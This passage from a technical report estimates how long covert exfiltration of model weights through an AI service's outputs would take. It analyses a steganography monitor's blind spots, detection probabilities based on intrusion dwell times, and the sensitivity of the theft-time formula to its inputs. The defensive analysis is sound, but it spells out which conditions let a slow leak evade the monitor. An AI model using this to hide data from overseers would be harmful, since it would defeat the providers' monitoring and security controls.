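| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.010, 0.024, 0.046 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.010, 0.026, 0.047 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.007, 0.017, 0.030 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

None of the harmless streams set off the alarm. That is encouraging, but the 1,000 streams for each model aren't independent trials, because they all reuse the same 250 answers. They mainly show that the order and selection of answers don't matter much.

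The monitor missed nearly all the slow leaks from OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixtures of experts, and both had three to four times as many harmless mismatches per token as the other two models, which makes a slow leak harder to pick out. Kimi K3 is also a mixture of experts, so the result may matter for the largest models. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that testing four models isn't enough to separate the effect of this design from the effects of the software and the model family.

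If the monitor misses a leak over 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, only about 265 bytes have escaped, at 0.030 bits per token. Stealing the central payload of 563 gigabytes would take about two billion times as many answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would miss a leak that long.

Waiting longer may not be enough, though. The monitor gains evidence only when a mismatch is more frequent than the highest plausible rate for harmless traffic, and its estimates of those rates come from just 125 answers per model. If a level of mismatch never occurred in those 125 answers, the monitor must still allow for a true rate of up to 5.6 per cent. With 12,500 answers and still no such mismatch, that limit would fall to 0.06 per cent. A large provider could easily collect that many, so the published results probably understate what the method can do on a real service. However, more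 data wouldn't remove the mismatches that harmless traffic does produce.

The missed leaks would also be slow. If each token takes 16 bits to send, a leak of 0.030 bits per token is 0.19 per cent of the traffic. An attacker who could read every answer from a service sending 1 terabyte a day would need about 530 days to steal a 1-terabyte model. At the same rate, a 200-megabyte adapter would take about two and a half hours. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such low rates don't protect small secrets.

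### What the failed alarm means for the 200-fold figure

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used Rinberg and colleagues' token classes to build the simplest possible alarm, which goes off as soon as one token counts as dangerous. It went off in 98 to 100 per cent of the harmless streams. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the alarm did worse than chance, because it went off in none of the attack streams.

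The false alarms don't undermine the 200-fold slowdown, because it is calculated from how much data acceptable tokens could carry, which doesn't depend on the rule a provider uses to raise the alarm. A stream of 250 answers contained roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce 5 to 11 false flags per stream, and an alarm that needs only one flag would almost certainly sound. The lowest false-alarm rate, 98.4 per cent, would be expected if just 4 of the 250 harmless answers contained a dangerous token.

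The alarm's failure to go off during attacks is a bigger problem. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model used for the 200-fold figure, it missed a leak of 0.12 bits per token. That is 0.75 per cent of 16 bits, which is above the supposed ceiling of 0.5 per cent and means a slowdown of about 130 times. This is probably because the ceiling assumes suspicious tokens stay as rare as they are in harmless traffic, and an alarm that ignores suspicious tokens doesn't enforce this. The comparison is not exact, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used one fixed classifier setting and calculated the leak rates instead of recovering real data.

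A provider that claims a 200-fold slowdown should therefore be able to show how it reacts when suspicious tokens become more common. Their monitor caught this leak after a median of 14 answers. For a text service that has such a monitor and meets the trust assumptions, 0.08 bits per token is a reasonable upper value for the hidden data. Without any checking, 3.75 bits per token is the only published starting point, and it could be several times too high or too low.

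### Turning discovery times into a daily chance

Brown and colleagues give no source for their p of 0.1 per cent, but experience with other intrusions offers a way to test it. Suppose that defenders discover half of all intrusions within D days. If the daily chance is constant, an intruder gets through D days unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^D, and this must equal one half. Solving for p gives

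p = 1 − 2^(−1/D)

A median of 10 days means a p of 6.7 per cent. A p of 0.1 per cent means a median of 693 days, or nearly two years. If a source gives an average instead of a median, p is 1 divided by the average.

Two large incident-response firms published figures in 2026 on how long the intrusions they investigated in 2025 lasted. Sophos found a median of three days, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026). The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, which Google owns, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that keeps a way into the network open, lasted 393 days on average.

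The table converts these times into p. The last two columns apply p to Brown and colleagues' compressed model, which takes 3.7 days to steal in the text-and-images profile and 187.5 days in the text profile.

| Intrusions | Time to discovery | p | Chance of 3.7 days unnoticed | Chance of 187.5 days unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, all | 3 days (median) | 21% | 43% | Practically zero |
| Mandiant, all | 14 days (median) | 4.8% | 83% | 0.01% |
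| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days (median) | 0.57% | 98% | 34% |
| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) | 0.25% | 99% | 62% |
| Brown and colleagues' assumption | 693 days (median) | 0.1% | 99.6% | 83% |

The choice of p decides the outcome of a six-month theft, but it matters little for a four-day theft unless the defender is as quick as those in the Sophos sample.

The espionage figure is the closest match to a patient, skilled thief of model weights. The Sophos sample is a poorer match because it includes customers of the company's managed detection and response service, which monitors their networks. MEA Tech Watch reports that the fall in discovery times was particularly notable among these customers. Some intrusions also come to light because the attacker reveals them, which someone stealing weights has no reason to do. The victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker in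 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and in 44 per cent of those involving ransomware.

An analyst should also check what period each source measures. Mandiant measures dwell time until the intruder is discovered, whereas *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) defines it as lasting until the intruder is removed. The second definition gives a longer time and a lower p. All these figures also start when the intruder first enters the network, but T starts later, once the attacker can read the weights.

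### Intrusions that nobody found

Discovery statistics cover only discovered intrusions. An intruder who entered a network in 2024 and is still there undetected does not appear in Mandiant's figures for 2025, and one who left unnoticed will never appear in any year's figures. The missing cases have the longest times, so the published medians are too short and the values of p calculated from them are too high.

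Nobody knows how many cases are missing. Suppose, for example, that 30 per cent of intrusions are never found and that defenders find the rest after a median of 14 days. Defenders would then take 25 days to find half of all intrusions. More importantly, the attacker's chance of success would never fall below 30 per cent, however long the theft took. If p were constant, a long enough theft would be almost certain to fail.

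Reporting delays and missing logs also hide long intrusions. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* looked at breaches affecting more than 500 Californians. It took two quarters for 65 per cent of the breaches from early 2012 to be reported, and three quarters for the same share of those from the end of 2021. Recent data therefore include too few of the breaches that are slow to be reported. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of its report, Kutscher (2026) points out that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. When an intrusion has lasted nearly 400 days, investigators can't see how it began, which makes its length hard to establish.

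### Why one value of p fits badly

Even among discovered intrusions, the daily chance of discovery doesn't look constant. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) examined 150 incidents from a public database that had exact discovery times, which averaged 198 days. With a constant daily chance, defenders would have found about 10 per cent of the incidents within 20 days, but they found 23 per cent. They found 33 per cent within 60 days and about 72 per cent within 198. These figures imply a daily chance of about 1.3 per cent for the first 20 days, 0.3 per cent for the next 40, and 0.6 per cent after that, up to day 198. The data are old, and the sample is small because more than half of the entries with some information about discovery time lacked an exact figure.

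*Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) found a similar pattern in another set of breaches. Victims identified 18 per cent of them on the day they happened, but a few took so long to identify that the average time was far above the median.

One explanation is that the figures mix careless intruders with careful ones. Suppose half of intruders are careless, with a median of 3 days to discovery, and half are careful, with a median of 122. The overall median is then about 12 days, close to Mandiant's 14. An analyst who converted that median into a single p would give a 187.5-day theft about a 1 in 60,000 chance of going unnoticed. The true chance would be 17 per cent, because nearly all the intruders still undetected after the first month are careful ones. A median for all intrusions is therefore unreliable for estimating the chance of detecting long thefts, and figures for espionage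 are much better.

For a skilled attacker, 0.5 per cent a day is a reasonable central value for p, close to what Mandiant's median discovery time for espionage implies. The plausible range is about 0.1 to 5 per cent. Mandiant's median for all intrusions implies the upper end, which would suit a developer that watches its servers unusually closely. The range includes Brown and colleagues' 0.1 per cent, which looks pessimistic next to any of the published discovery times, because those times leave out intruders who were never caught. If the theft would take months, the analyst should also include a separate chance that nobody ever notices, because a constant p above zero implies that someone eventually will.

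## Varying one assumption at a time

In the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis, the analyst chooses a base case and gives each input a low and a high value, with a reason for both. The analyst then sets one input at a time to its low and high values, holds the others at their base values, and records how much T changes. Analysts usually show the results in a tornado chart, which *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) describes. The chart has one horizontal bar for each input, sorted with the longest at the top, and a vertical line marking the base result.

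The base case is the compressed text profile of Brown and colleagues, which gives a T of 187.5 days. It assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at half a bit each, 240,000 bits of traffic per user per day, 200,000 attacker-controlled accounts, and a hidden fraction of 0.1.

### Why the formula alone cannot rank the inputs

Elasticity is the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1 per cent. In the formula for T, the number of parameters and the bits per parameter are in the numerator, so each has an elasticity of +1. Traffic per user, the number of accounts and the hidden fraction are in the denominator, so each has an elasticity of −1. Doubling the parameters doubles T, and doubling the accounts halves it. A given percentage error is therefore equally serious in any of these inputs.

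*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes a common version of the method, which raises each input by the same fraction of its base value and compares the fractional changes in the result. A 10 per cent increase in an input raises T by 10 per cent for two of the inputs and lowers it by 9.1 per cent for the other three, whatever the base case. This helps catch spreadsheet mistakes, because any other figure means a formula is wrong, but it can't show which input deserves more research.

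A spider diagram, which plots the result against percentage changes in each input, has the same problem. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) criticises it for changing all inputs by the same percentages, which is rarely realistic. For T, the diagram would have only two distinct lines, one shared by the inputs in the numerator and one by those in the denominator.

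The inputs differ in how uncertain they are. The number of parameters might be wrong by a factor of three and the number of accounts by a factor of a hundred, so the accounts matter more even though both elasticities have the same size. The range chosen for each input therefore decides the ranking. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, when they applied several more advanced methods to three simulation models. The methods mostly agreed on which inputs mattered most, but the choice of ranges was "particularly critical" for all of them.

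### Example ranges and the resulting times

The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* lists several sources for an input's range: expert opinion, published values, past observations and the input's physical meaning. The ranges below draw on most of these sources, but they are illustrative, and an analyst with better information should replace them.

The range for parameters is the one given earlier for a leading model of undisclosed size. Bits per parameter run from 0.5, the earlier low value, to 16, which means no compression. The upper ends for accounts and the hidden fraction are Brown and colleagues' limits. Both lower ends are a hundred times smaller, for accounts because nobody has published a count of fake ones, and for the hidden fraction because checking answers on a trusted server could reduce it to about 0.002.

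Traffic per user has two rows. One covers a tenfold error in either direction for a text service, and the other covers all four media profiles.

| Input | Range | T across the range | Longest T divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per user, all media profiles | 240,000 to 9.24 billion bits | 187.5 days to 7 minutes | 38,500 |
| Attacker-controlled accounts | 2,000 to 200,000 | 18,750 to 187.5 days | 100 |
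| Hidden fraction | 0.001 to 0.1 | 18,750 to 187.5 days | 100 |
| Traffic per user, text only | 24,000 to 2.4 million bits | 1,875 to 19 days | 100 |
| Bits per parameter | 0.5 to 16 | 187.5 to 6,000 days | 32 |
| Parameters | 1 to 6 trillion | 104 to 625 days | 6 |

The order of the bars depends on whether the chart's axis is logarithmic or linear. The table ranks the inputs by ratio, as a logarithmic axis would. On a linear axis in days, the bars for accounts and the hidden fraction would each be about 18,560 days long, and the bar for all media profiles would be the shortest of the six because T can't fall by more than 187.5 days. A reader would conclude that the choice of media hardly matters, although it can cut the time for a theft from six months to seven minutes. A chart of T should therefore have a logarithmic axis.

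The order also depends on how the analyst divides the inputs. Accounts and the hidden fraction each have a ratio of 100, but they affect T only through their product. If the analyst combines them into a single input, the covert share, its ratio is 10,000 and its bar is far longer than any other except media's.

The text-only traffic row shows uncertainty about how much people use a service, while the media traffic row mostly reflects differences between products. A developer would therefore do better to fix the media profile and draw a separate chart for each service. An outsider who doesn't know how the system is built needs the wider range.

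### Where the published case sits

The base case uses the values for accounts, hidden fraction and bits per parameter that give the shortest T within their ranges, so changing any of the three can only lengthen the theft. With 20,000 accounts and a hidden fraction of 0.01, the middle values on a logarithmic scale, T is 18,750 days, or 51 years. The base case's 187.5 days is therefore close to a worst case for a text service, and quoting it as typical makes theft look much easier than the ranges suggest.

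It isn't a guaranteed minimum, though, because the limit of 200,000 accounts is a guess. With 2 million accounts, under 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's weekly users, T would be 19 days if each account received as much traffic as in the base case. An analyst who wants a range for the number of accounts, instead of a test of the published limit, would need to extend the bar in both directions.

### Break-even values

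A range shows how far T could move, but a defender often needs to know whether T could cross a particular threshold. Suppose a developer's incident-response team needs up to 30 days to find and stop a theft. In the base case, T is more than six months. The break-even value of an input is the value at which T would be exactly 30 days, with all other inputs unchanged.

The British finance ministry uses the same idea, which it calls a "switching value", to judge public spending. Analysts set the result to the threshold and solve for the input. In the worked example in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project has benefits of £3,540,000 and running costs of £958,000, so it stops being worth doing if the initial investment exceeds £2,582,000. The planned investment is £2,000,000, so it could overrun by 29 per cent before reaching that limit.

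The base-case T is 6.25 times the 30-day threshold, and its elasticity with respect to every input is +1 or −1. For a change in one input to bring T down to the threshold, an input in the numerator has to fall by a factor of 6.25, or one in the denominator has to rise by the same factor.

| Input | Base value | Break-even value for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Compression from 16 bits | 32-fold | 200-fold |
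| Parameters | 1.8 trillion | 288 billion |
| Attacker-controlled accounts | 200,000 | 1.25 million |
| Hidden fraction | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| Traffic per user per day | 240,000 bits | 1.5 million bits |

The factor is the same in every row, but some of these changes are much more plausible than others.

Compressing the weights 200-fold would leave 0.08 bits per parameter. That is far below 0.58 bits, where a tested copy had already lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Ordinary text cannot reach a hidden fraction of 0.625. Each token takes up about 36 bits as text, but choosing freely from the whole vocabulary can convey at most about 16 bits per token, so the hidden fraction would be about 0.44 even if the entire answer encoded stolen data.

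The break-even number of accounts is 1.25 per cent of the 100 million users in the base case, about six times the share at which Brown and colleagues expect a defender to notice. A 288-billion-parameter model falls below the range of sizes assumed for leading models, but developers do run models of that size. A developer that applies the 187.5-day estimate to a smaller model would overestimate how long it would take to steal.

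Traffic is the assumption that can most easily pass its break-even value. That value is 1.26 million bits above the base, and one image takes 12 million bits, so one image per user every nine days would be enough. If a text service added a modest image feature, T could fall from comfortable to inadequate without any change in the attacker's abilities, provided that the images leave through the servers that hold the weights. For a developer relying on the 187.5 days, confirming that images don't leave through those servers is more urgent than refining the compression estimate.

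Break-even values calculated by varying one input at a time make a conclusion look safer than it is, because inputs can change together. With 500,000 accounts and a hidden fraction of 0.25, T is also 30 days, although these two inputs have each changed by a factor of only 2.5. If all five inputs in the table changed in the attacker's favour, each would have to change by a factor of only 1.44 for T to reach 30 days.

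### Inputs to the chance of success

The daily detection probability p has no bar in the table because it doesn't appear in the formula for T. It affects only the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed, (1 − p)^T. The logarithm of that chance is T × ln(1 − p), so if T rises by 1 per cent, the chance of success changes by about T × ln(1 − p) per cent. The elasticity of success with respect to T is therefore

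ln(1 − p) × T

For small values of p, this is close to −p × T. Unlike the elasticities of T itself, it depends on the base case.

| Case | T | p | Chance of success | Elasticity with respect to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images, compressed | 3.7 days | 0.1% | 99.6% | −0.004 |
| Text, compressed | 187.5 days | 0.1% | 83% | −0.19 |
| Text, compressed | 187.5 days | 0.5% | 39% | −0.94 |
| Text, uncompressed | 6,000 days | 0.1% | 0.2% | −6.0 |

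The inputs matter most when p × T is near 1. When it is far below 1, the theft will probably succeed, and moderate changes to the inputs make little difference. In the first row, a defender who doubled T would lower the chance of success only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent. In the last row, where p × T is well above 1, raising T by 1 per cent lowers the chance by about 6 per cent of its value, but the chance is already so small that this hardly matters.

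In the base case, p is one of the most important inputs. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 per cent a day, the plausible range for a skilled attacker, cuts the chance of success from 83 per cent to about 1 in 15,000. The attacker has an even chance when p is 0.37 per cent. Discovery times for espionage suggest a higher value, 0.5 per cent, at which the six-month theft is more likely to fail, but a defensible value below 0.37 per cent would make it more likely to succeed.

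Halving the model's size always halves T but can leave the chance of success almost unchanged, so an analyst should draw a separate chart for each.

### Interactions the bars leave out

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that this happens even in a product as simple as quantity times price, and that changing one input at a time can't reveal it. In the formula for T, cutting the number of accounts from 200,000 to 20,000 adds 1,687.5 days, and cutting the hidden fraction from 0.1 to 0.01 adds the same. Adding both increases to the original T gives 3,562.5 days, but changing both inputs together gives 18,750.

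The next table gives T in days for nine combinations of the two inputs.

| Accounts | Hidden fraction 0.1 | Hidden fraction 0.01 | Hidden fraction 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 187.5 | 1,875 | 18,750 |
| 20,000 | 1,875 | 18,750 | 187,500 |
| 2,000 | 18,750 | 187,500 | 1,875,000 |

A one-at-a-time analysis covers only the first row and first column of the table. It leaves out the other four cells, which include the case where both inputs take their middle values and the longest T, over 5,000 years.

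For T alone, a logarithmic scale largely solves this problem. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so on that scale a given change in one input shifts T by the same distance whatever the values of the other inputs, and an analyst can combine two bars by multiplying their ratios. Taking the logarithm of every quantity makes the formula for T linear, which addresses the standard objection that the method works only for linear models.

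That doesn't fix the chart for the chance of success. In the compressed text profile, with p at 0.1 per cent, a tenfold cut in accounts lowers the chance from 83 to 15 per cent, but in the compressed text-and-images profile it lowers it only from 99.6 to 96 per cent. An analyst would therefore make finding fake accounts a priority if they started from the first profile, but conclude that it hardly helps if they started from the second.

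### How little of the possible space the method explores

The other main criticism is geometric. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) offered it as a "possibly definitive argument" against the method, which they described as the most popular in the literature, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) set out the steps of the argument in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*.

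If each input is one dimension of a cube with sides of length 1, every point in the cube is one combination of values, and the base case is at the centre. Moving one input to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, half a unit from the centre. All the points that the analyst tests therefore lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which leaves out the corners. The ball fills about half of the cube when there are three inputs, but only 0.25 per cent when there are ten.

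T has five inputs when the payload is split into the number of parameters and the bits per parameter. The ball then fills π²/60 of the cube, or 16 per cent, and the remaining 84 per cent contains every combination in which several inputs are far from their base values at once. Even 16 per cent overstates the method's coverage, because the analyst tests only points along five lines through the ball. Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues (2025) call the ball's share a very generous upper bound for this reason in *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, a study of a battery model.

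The ball doesn't describe the published case exactly, because that case isn't at the centre of the example ranges. Three of the five inputs start at one end of their range, so an analyst who varies one input at a time stays on the surface of the cube.

Varying one assumption at a time also makes the overall uncertainty look too small. Saltelli and colleagues found that some researchers take the lowest and highest results from such an analysis as the full range of a model's output. For a text service, doing this with the table of example ranges would give 19 to 18,750 days, a thousandfold range. But T is 10 days if every input takes its most dangerous value and about 5.5 million years if every input takes its safest, a 192 million-fold range. Neither extreme is likely, but the bars don't show how unlikely they are or where most of the probability lies between them.

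### How common the fault is

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas. They classed 34 per cent as changing one input at a time and 41 per cent as using global methods, which vary the inputs together. In the other 25 per cent, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. Only 7 per cent of the papers used a clearly linear model.

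Their estimate of how many papers were inadequate depends on the definition. The abstract reports that 42 per cent failed to explore the possible inputs properly. The conclusion gives up to 65 per cent, or just over 20 per cent if every model of unclear form is assumed to be linear. Even the lowest figure is high for papers that other researchers are likely to copy.

Kozlova and Yeomans found a more extreme pattern in a single field, real options analysis, which puts a value on the freedom to delay or change an investment. Of 131 papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis, 66 per cent changed one input at a time and only four used global methods.

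People keep varying one assumption at a time partly because the results are easy to interpret. If only one input has changed, it must have caused the change in the result. *Sensitivity Analysis* recommends the method as a quick preliminary check, to be followed by fuller methods.

Saltelli and colleagues also suggest a less innocent reason. Carrying all the uncertainty through to the result may produce an inconveniently wide range, and analysts may then be tempted to narrow the inputs until the result looks better. For example, a developer that wanted to show that theft takes years could assume the attacker has at most 20,000 accounts, which raises the estimate from 187.5 days to more than five years. An auditor should therefore ask for the reason behind each end of each range before looking at the chart.

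## Varying all assumptions together

Global methods vary all the inputs at once. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish two stages that researchers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis first measures how uncertain the result is, and sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of that uncertainty comes from each input.

Nobody appears to have published either stage for T, and Brown and colleagues give no distributions to start from. The figures for T below are therefore this report's own calculations. They use the same example ranges as the earlier analysis that varied one assumption at a time, and are only as reliable as those ranges.

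### From ranges to distributions

Turning a range into a distribution means assigning probabilities to the values within it. For inputs that could be wrong by factors of ten, a log-uniform distribution is a reasonable default because it makes every tenfold step equally likely. If the number of attacker-controlled accounts N lies between 2,000 and 200,000, this distribution makes the attacker as likely to have fewer than 20,000 accounts as more. A uniform distribution over the same range would put 91 per cent of the probability above 20,000, which is a strong claim for an analyst who doesn't know whether N is in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands.

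Using a log-uniform distribution still means assuming that values outside the range are impossible and that, on a logarithmic scale, values near the ends are as likely as those in the middle. An analyst who favours a central value could instead use a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on that scale.

The Drake equation, a close parallel from astronomy, multiplies seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains. Some of those factors are uncertain by many powers of ten. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) replaced the usual single guesses with distributions, most of them log-uniform. For example, they let the lifetime of a civilisation range from 100 to 10 billion years. They also objected to calling a product of guesses an order-of-magnitude estimate, since uncertain factors can spread the result over far more than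 one order. Brown and colleagues call their inputs order-of-magnitude estimates, so the objection applies to T as well.

The next step is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates T, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, 10 million bits of traffic per user per day, 10,000 accounts and a hidden fraction of 0.02, which gives a T of 4,000 days. Sorting the results gives the percentiles. For instance, one draw in 20 gives a T below the 5th percentile.

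The formula for T is simple enough that the percentiles in the next table can be calculated exactly, though a large sample would give nearly the same figures. In the first column, traffic per user ranges across all four media profiles, from 240,000 to 9.24 billion bits a day. In the second, which covers a text service, it ranges from 24,000 to 2.4 million bits a day.

| Result | All media profiles | Text only |
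|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of T | 1.6 days | 5.7 years |
| Median | 2 years | 395 years |
| Mean | 312 years | 7,100 years |
| 95th percentile | 920 years | 27,000 years |
| Chance that T is under 30 days | 22% | 0.002% |
| Chance that T is under a year | 43% | 0.8% |

Brown and colleagues' inputs give 187.5 days for a compressed model and a text service. Only about one in 360 of the second column's draws is shorter.

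### Why the lower tail matters more than the mean

With all media profiles, the mean of T is 312 years, although half of the draws are under two years and 90 per cent are below the mean. A few draws of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of years raise the mean. They have no bearing on security, because the model will be worthless long before then. A developer who quoted the mean would mainly be reporting how long theft takes in the safest cases.

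Sandberg and colleagues found the same gap, with a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. They also built a toy example to show the problem with using single guesses. It multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, to get the chance of intelligent life at a given star. Using the central value of every factor gives 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion, and practically no chance that the galaxy is empty. When they sampled the factors instead, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time. For T, setting every input to its middle value on a logarithmic scale gives two years, which doesn't show the 22 per cent chance of a theft in under 30 days.

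The probability that a theft would finish within days or weeks, before the slow regime described by Rinberg and colleagues begins, is more useful to a defender than any average time.

Estimated times are usually short only when several inputs are unfavourable at once. *Metamodel-based methodology for uncertainty propagation and global sensitivity analysis* (2026), a study of floods from collapsed mining-waste dams, found that floods arrived earliest in simulations that combined a rapid breach, a large breach and waste that flowed easily.

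The tail is also the least reliable part of the distribution, because it depends on where the ranges end. The example range for N stops at 200,000 accounts, which is only a guess. If the range ran from 20,000 to 2 million instead, the median for a text service would fall tenfold, from 395 years to about 40, but the chance of a theft in under 30 days would rise about 300-fold, from 1 in 55,000 to 1 in 170. With all media profiles, that chance would rise from 22 to 42 per cent. An auditor should therefore check the ends of the ranges before taking comfort from a very small tail probability.

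Sampling error makes the problem worse for rare events. With 10,000 draws, the estimate of a 22 per cent probability has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points, but a 1-in-55,000 event would probably not occur at all. The estimate of the mean would also be imprecise, with a standard error of 8 per cent of its value, because it depends heavily on how many extreme draws occur.

### Sobol' indices

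Once the distribution of the result is known, the analyst can divide its variance, a standard measure of spread, among the inputs. The usual tools are two indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

If we sort the draws into groups with nearly the same value of Xᵢ and average Y within each group, large differences between the averages show that Xᵢ matters by itself. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes the index as the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of Xᵢ.

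The total-order index works from the other side. It measures how much Y still varies when every input except Xᵢ is known:

Sₜᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total-order index of Xᵢ also includes all its effects in combination with other inputs. Homma and Saltelli introduced it, according to *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014). When the inputs are independent, the total-order index is at least as large as the first-order one, and the difference between them is the effect of interactions. An input with a high first-order index is worth measuring better, while the analyst can fix an input at any plausible value if its total-order index is near zero.

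### Dividing the variance of log T by hand

Most models need thousands of runs to estimate these indices, but T doesn't, because its logarithm is a sum:

log T = log(parameters) + log(bits per parameter) − log E − log N − log s

The variance of a sum or difference of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. If an input is log-uniform over a range w powers of ten wide, its base-10 logarithm has variance w²/12. The 12 is the same for every input and cancels, so each input's share of the total variance is its squared width divided by the sum of all the squared widths.

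With all media profiles included, traffic per user (E) spans a factor of 38,500, or 4.59 powers of ten, and contributes 4.59 squared, or 21.0, to the total. The number of accounts and the hidden fraction each span two powers of ten and contribute 4 each. Bits per parameter (a 32-fold range) contributes 2.3, and the number of parameters (a sixfold range) contributes 0.6. The total is 31.9, so traffic per user makes up 66 per cent of it.

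| Input | All media profiles | Text only, hundredfold range for E | Text only, tenfold range for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per user, E | 66% | 27% | 8% |
| Attacker-controlled accounts, N | 12.5% | 27% | 34% |
| Hidden fraction, s | 12.5% | 27% | 34% |
| Bits per parameter | 7% | 15% | 19% |
| Parameters | 2% | 4% | 5% |

These are both first-order and total-order indices, because a sum has no interactions.

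The last two columns describe the same kind of service and differ only in what the analyst knows about its traffic. The hundredfold range is the one used in the one-at-a-time analysis. An analyst who has compared word counts with a company's published totals might narrow it to a tenfold range, say 76,000 to 760,000 bits a day. This halves the range's width in powers of ten, which cuts the contribution of E to a quarter and its share from 27 to 8 per cent. The shares of N and s rise to 34 per cent each, although the analyst has learned nothing new about them. Because the percentages depend on the relative widths of the chosen ranges, a published table of Sobol' indices is of little use unless it also lists those ranges.

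Multiplying both ends of a range by the same factor doesn't change any of the shares. If N ran from 20,000 to 2 million, the table would stay the same, but every percentile of T would be a tenth as large. An analyst therefore has to report the percentiles as well as the shares.

Most of the range for traffic reflects differences between products, so the 66 per cent for traffic is real uncertainty only for an outsider. The developer chooses whether images, sound and video leave through the servers that hold the weights, and the 66 per cent indicates how far that choice can move T. Once the choice is made, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the accounts and the hidden fraction.

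Removing two thirds of the variance also reduces the uncertainty in T less than it seems to. With all media profiles, log T has a standard deviation of 1.63, so a typical draw differs from the median by a factor of about 43. Fixing traffic at exactly 240,000 bits a day would reduce that factor to 9, which is a large improvement but still leaves T uncertain by nearly a factor of ten in either direction.

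The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. A log-uniform range for traffic implies that every value between text and video is plausible, but a real service is likely to be near one of a few levels. If traffic can only match one of the four media profiles, each equally likely, its share rises from 66 to 76 per cent because the two extreme profiles become more probable.

Combining inputs can also overstate their importance. Accounts and the hidden fraction together make up the covert share, which spans a 10,000-fold range. With all media profiles included, the two inputs contribute 25 per cent of the variance, the sum of their separate contributions. Replacing them with a single log-uniform covert share over the same range would raise that to 40 per cent, because a log-uniform distribution makes the extremes as likely as the middle, whereas two independent inputs seldom reach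 their extremes together.

### The same inputs on a scale of days

The choice to take the logarithm affects the Sobol' indices. The next table compares the shares for log T with the indices for T in days, using all media profiles. The indices for T also have an exact formula when T is a product of independent inputs.

| Input | Share of log T | T in days: first-order | T in days: total-order |
|---|---|---|---|
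| Traffic per user | 66% | 6.4% | 82% |
| Accounts | 12.5% | 2.0% | 58% |
| Hidden fraction | 12.5% | 2.0% | 58% |
| Bits per parameter | 7% | 1.3% | 46% |
| Parameters | 2% | 0.4% | 21% |

When the time is measured in days, the first-order indices add up to 12 per cent of the variance. The other 88 per cent comes from interactions, because a tenfold cut in accounts can add anything from half an hour to many thousands of years, depending on the other inputs. The total-order indices add up to 266 per cent because they count each interaction once for every input involved. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025), a cancer-treatment study, gives the general rule that, with independent inputs, total-order indices add up to exactly 100 per cent only if the model is purely additive.

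The inputs rank in the same order on both scales here, but that isn't guaranteed. *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* (Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues, 2014) discusses the difficulty of translating results for a transformed output back to the original output. In *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a groundwater study, the researchers expected the important inputs to be much the same with and without logarithms. A study of nuclear waste found a case where they differed.

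*Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Becker, 2014) used models of radiation leaking from hypothetical radioactive waste repositories in German salt formations. Like T, the radiation doses spanned several powers of ten. In one model, the 25 highest results from 3,000 runs produced half of the variance, so the indices depended heavily on fewer than 1 per cent of the runs. In another model, the rate at which the rock closed in on the waste had the largest first-order index for most of the period, up to 0.2. After Becker rescaled the doses to reduce the weight of extreme values, the initial permeability of a seal had the largest index, peaking at 0.3 to 0.38.

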